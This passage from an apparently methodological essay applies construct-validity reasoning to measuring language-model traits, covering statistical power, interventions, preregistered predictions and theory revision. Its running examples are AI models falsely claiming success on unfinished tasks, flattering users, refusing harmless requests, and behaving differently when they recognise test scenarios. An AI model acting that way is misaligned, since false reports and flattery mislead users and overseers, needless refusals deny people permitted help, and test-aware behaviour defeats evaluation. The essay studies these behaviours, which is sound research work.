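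Researchers can also ask how many models they would need to detect a link of a given size. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result,

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ z)² + 3

| True correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| .50 | about 29 |
| .30 | about 85 |
| .20 | about 194 |

With 25 models, a study has only about a 31 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of .30. A correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant in a sample that size, so anyone who reads only the significant results will think the link is stronger than it is.

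Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, which is a large sample by current standards, though they call it small for studying individual differences. Even with 56 independent models, a correlation of .30 would have a 95% confidence interval of .04 to .52, and theirs were not all independent, since they included several sizes from the same family. Testing many correlations also produces false positives. If all the measures in the example were pure noise, about three of the 66 correlations in the matrix would still be significant at the .05 level.

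### Tests by intervention

Interventions can be tested on a single model, so they avoid the shortage of models. Suppose a model falsely claims success on 40 per cent of incomplete tasks, and a researcher wants to know whether making it more sycophantic raises that to 50 per cent. Testing each version on about 390 incomplete tasks would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase of that size. Sühr and colleagues list the ability to change a subject and test it again as one of machine learning's advantages over psychology.

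Adding tasks only measures one altered copy more precisely, though. To support a claim about what a kind of training does, the researcher has to repeat the training. Suppose the effect on false claims varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. Comparing five altered copies with five control copies leaves a standard error of about 6 points, so a true effect of 10 points could easily be missed. With twenty of each, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

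Cronbach and Meehl thought retesting people after an experimental intervention was more powerful than just retesting them later. In their example, coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test. If their schoolwork improves too, the test still looks like a measure of intelligence, but if it doesn't, the test is a poor one. Similarly, a researcher who fine-tunes a model on flattering replies should check whether it also flatters users in conversations unlike the training examples.

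Now suppose the model becomes more sycophantic and its false claims also increase. The researcher has learned that this intervention raised both in this model. Sycophancy may not have caused the false claims, because the intervention could have changed them directly. Using several kinds of intervention helps to tell these apart. Here are some invented results:

| How the researcher raised sycophancy | Rise in sycophancy | Rise in false claims |
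|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | 30 points | 2 points |
| Fine-tuning on flattering replies | 20 points | 15 points |
| Steering | 25 points | 12 points |

If sycophancy itself produced false claims, a larger rise in sycophancy should bring a larger rise in false claims, whatever the method. Here the instruction raised sycophancy the most and false claims the least. Fine-tuning and steering probably changed something else as well, such as the model's general willingness to mislead. Flattery on instruction might also be a different behavior from habitual flattery, which the researcher could check by comparing the replies.

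Two traits can be correlated across models even if changing one of them in a single model doesn't change the other. If sycophancy and false claims go together because graders reward both, making one model more sycophantic by some other means shouldn't change how often it makes false claims.

The training and persona accounts predict the same correlation across models, but a fine-tuning experiment can separate them. The researcher fine-tunes a model on replies that endorse users' mistakes, with no examples of reports on finished work. If the persona account is right, the model should then make more false claims about its work, because the replies suggest a character who tells people what they want to hear. If the training account is right, the rate of false claims should stay the same, because nothing has rewarded them.

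### Predictions fixed in advance

Researchers should write down their predictions before they see the results, and publish or deposit them somewhere that records the date. Predicting only the sign of a correlation is too vague. For example, human theory and the persona account both predict a negative correlation between sycophancy and refusal of harmless requests. A useful entry would name the measures (scored behaviour for sycophancy, human ratings for refusal) and the population (40 independent chat models under their default prompts). It would also give the expected correlation, such as −.40, and the result that would count as failure, such as any correlation above −.10.

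The researcher can check in advance how often the rule will give the right result. Using it, the researcher would wrongly conclude failure in about 2 per cent of studies if the true correlation is −.40, and correctly conclude failure in about 73 per cent if the true correlation is zero.

Holding back some behaviours while building the network also helps. The researcher could develop all the scoring rules without looking at, for example, whether models admit a mistake when a user catches it, and then use the network to predict which models will. Cronbach and Meehl describe how a new kind of test can overturn an interpretation that seemed secure. In their example, a psychologist finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate with one another. He decides that intelligence is skill with words, and finds that low scorers struggle to express themselves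 and misread complicated directions. Then a block puzzle with mimed instructions turns out to correlate with the other tests, exposing an error that more tests using words would never have revealed.

For language models, the behaviours held back for testing should differ in kind from those the researcher has studied. A researcher who built a network from chat conversations could test whether it predicts what a model does with a command line. The researcher should also hold back a few models where possible.

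### When a prediction fails

Freiesleben sets out the work as a cycle of four steps:

1. Define the network, including the tasks that make up each capability and its expected relations to other capabilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. Check that its items represent the task, that separately built benchmarks for the same task agree, and that scores predict the practical outcomes they are meant to predict.
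3. Combine the task scores into a score for each capability, compute the scores for many models and compare the correlations with the network.
4. Resolve any conflict by changing the benchmarks or the network, then go back to the step that changed.

The last step is the hard one because it is an instance of the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that a scientist never tests a hypothesis by itself, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. When a correlation doesn't match the prediction, the measure may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or both. Freiesleben advises doubting the benchmark first in most cases, because researchers are only beginning to validate benchmarks properly.

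How good that advice is depends on what the researcher believed beforehand. Suppose a prediction fails 10 per cent of the time when the theory and the benchmark are both right, 90 per cent when only the theory is wrong, and 80 per cent when the benchmark is bad. These figures and the starting beliefs below are invented.

| Before the test | Chance the theory is wrong after a failure | Chance the benchmark is bad after a failure |
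|---|---|---|
| Theory 90% likely to be right, benchmark 50% likely to be good | 17% | 82% |
| Theory 50% likely to be right, benchmark 80% likely to be good | 79% | 29% |

The top row is the situation Freiesleben has in mind, where a theory of human abilities has decades of support and the benchmark is new. Even there, the theory's 90 per cent comes from evidence about people, so a researcher should start with a lower figure for models. The bottom row is closer to the example network, whose signs rest on argument alone, so doubting the benchmark first would protect a weak theory.

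The advice to check the benchmark first does more harm when researchers follow it only after a prediction fails. If they look for flaws in a benchmark whenever its results contradict the theory and accept it whenever they agree, the theory will look better supported than it is. Researchers should run the same checks on every benchmark before anyone looks at the correlation it is meant to test. Starting with the benchmark still makes practical sense, because checking it usually takes less work than rebuilding a theory.

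Suppose the link between sycophancy and refusal fails. The researcher expected a correlation of −.40, but across the 40 models it is .05, with an interval from −.27 to .36. She checks the benchmarks first. Behaviour and human ratings correlated at .50 for sycophancy and .65 for refusal, so both measures have some support. A copy of one model that she trained to refuse more harmless requests also scored higher on refusal, as it should. But her sycophancy benchmark correlates at only .20 with one that another group built. Hers contains only factual questions, while theirs also includes opinions and requests for feedback.

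That is a specific fault, so she repairs the benchmark and repeats the study with new prompts, adding the models she held back. She decides to make no further repairs. If the correlation is near zero again, she stops blaming the benchmark, deletes the link and gives the network a new version number. The training account, which predicted no relation, then gains some support, and the human and persona accounts lose some.

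A defender of the persona account might say that the link exists but is weaker, perhaps −.20. That is possible, since a true correlation of −.20 would meet the researcher's criterion for failure about 27 per cent of the time. But reliably detecting a link of that size would take about 194 independent models, so nobody could test the new claim by correlation. The defender should have to predict the result of an intervention, such as how far refusals would fall when a researcher trains a model to be more sycophantic.

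Cronbach and Meehl treat this kind of choice as a gamble about where to invest effort. They say the developer of a test may privately conclude that the theory is wrong, but warn that "this way lies delusion" unless he goes on to work with a better theory. They say someone who only wants to use the test should stop using it until the conflict is resolved. For example, a company choosing a chatbot for a hospital shouldn't rely on a sycophancy score while researchers still disagree about what it measures.

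### Revisions that explain more

When a network fails a test, Cronbach and Meehl allow a researcher to split a construct in two or add a condition under which a link holds, provided she then tests the change on new data. They accept an addition to a network if it leads to predictions that observation confirms, or if it reduces the number of laws needed to predict the same observations.

Suppose the researcher proposes that sycophancy and refusal are negatively related only where raters marked down refusals, and unrelated where a separate safety process decided what to refuse. This revision explains the failed result. It also predicts that if she trains copies of one model under each arrangement, the two traits will be negatively related only in the copies whose raters marked down refusals. She hasn't tested this yet, and a test could show within weeks that the revision is wrong.

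A revision that merely rescues the theory rules out no future result. For example, she might say that the link holds except in the seven models that went against it, which she calls unusual, or that those models are only pretending to be agreeable, without naming any behaviour that would reveal the pretence. Another warning sign is a condition that applies only to the link that failed. If the raters' treatment of refusals matters so much, it should also affect how refusal relates to verbosity, and perhaps change a prediction that had previously succeeded. A researcher who won't apply the condition there probably doesn't believe it.

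Splitting a construct needs the same scrutiny. If a researcher divides sycophancy into endorsing false beliefs and giving undeserved praise, the two should relate differently to at least one other variable. Otherwise, the split has given her twice as many chances to find a correlation she predicted.

It helps to keep a list of every revision, noting how many free choices it added and how many new predictions it passed. A network that has needed five exceptions for six links is poorly supported, even if each exception seemed reasonable when it was added.

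### Whether measures and theory only vouch for each other

One objection is that this process is circular, because researchers judge the measures by whether they fit the theory and the theory by whether it fits the measures. When both are new, each may have no support except the other. Sühr and colleagues describe an imaginary benchmark, IntelliBench, that has this problem because its only support is its agreement with older benchmarks. If those never measured intelligence, agreeing with them is evidence that IntelliBench doesn't measure it either.

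The objection isn't decisive, because some evidence depends on neither the scores nor the theory. Anyone can check a log to see whether an agent opened a file. A researcher also knows which copy of a model she trained to overclaim, so a measure of false claims has to give that copy a higher score. Cronbach and Meehl mention a similar test for people, in which two psychologists checked a questionnaire on attitudes to the church by comparing church members with people who didn't go. The psychologists weren't trying to measure churchgoing, but if the two groups had scored the same, the questionnaire would have been in serious doubt.

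A measure can come to be trusted over the standard that first validated it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which was first checked against touch and later replaced it as the standard. They compare this to lifting oneself by one's bootstraps. The change was legitimate because thermometer readings were also regularly related to things other than touch. For example, they rose almost linearly with the pressure of a gas. Researchers could likewise reasonably trust a behavioural measure of sycophancy over human raters if it first agreed with them and then predicted the effects of fine-tuning better than their scores did.

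These outside checks show that a measure responds to something real and that the theory predicts some of its effects, but not that the measure has the right name. A measure of "false claims" that passed every check might instead reflect how optimistic a model is about its own work. Freiesleben thinks that coherence between theory and data partially justifies using the vocabulary of human psychology about models, and the justification does seem partial. Testing further predictions, such as whether the model is also too optimistic about other agents' work, could narrow down what the measure is picking up.

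### Testing again on new models

Developers replace their models so quickly that a network may be out of date by the time researchers have tested it. Sometimes the old models are no longer available. Meyer and colleagues queried the commercial models on two dates in spring 2026, and one of the identifiers they used, for a preview version of Gemini, has since been retired. Researchers should save full transcripts so that others can at least rescore the old replies with new rules.

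Comparing correlations between generations won't reveal much. If a correlation were .50 in 30 independent models from one year and .20 in 30 from the next, the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The correlation would have to drop from .50 to almost zero for the change to be significant.

A researcher can save effort by repeating only a small part of the work with each generation of models. She would first check that the measures still work, by seeing whether behaviour still matches human ratings for each construct and whether a copy trained to show the trait still scores higher. If a newer model recognises the test scenarios, it may behave differently in them than elsewhere, and testing the links would then be pointless. If the measures still work, she can repeat two or three interventions on one model from the new generation, choosing the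 links on which the accounts differ.

Changes between generations can also test the theory if the developer discloses them. Suppose a developer announces that its graders now check agents' work before scoring their reports. The training account predicts that false claims will become less common and less strongly linked with sycophancy, while the link between refusing dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones will stay the same. Researchers could publish these predictions on the day of the announcement. If the link between false claims and sycophancy then weakens, that would support the theory more than finding the same correlation again in another generation. If the developer doesn't disclose what changed, researchers can only measure whether the old links survive, and treat each one as unconfirmed for the new models until they have measured it.
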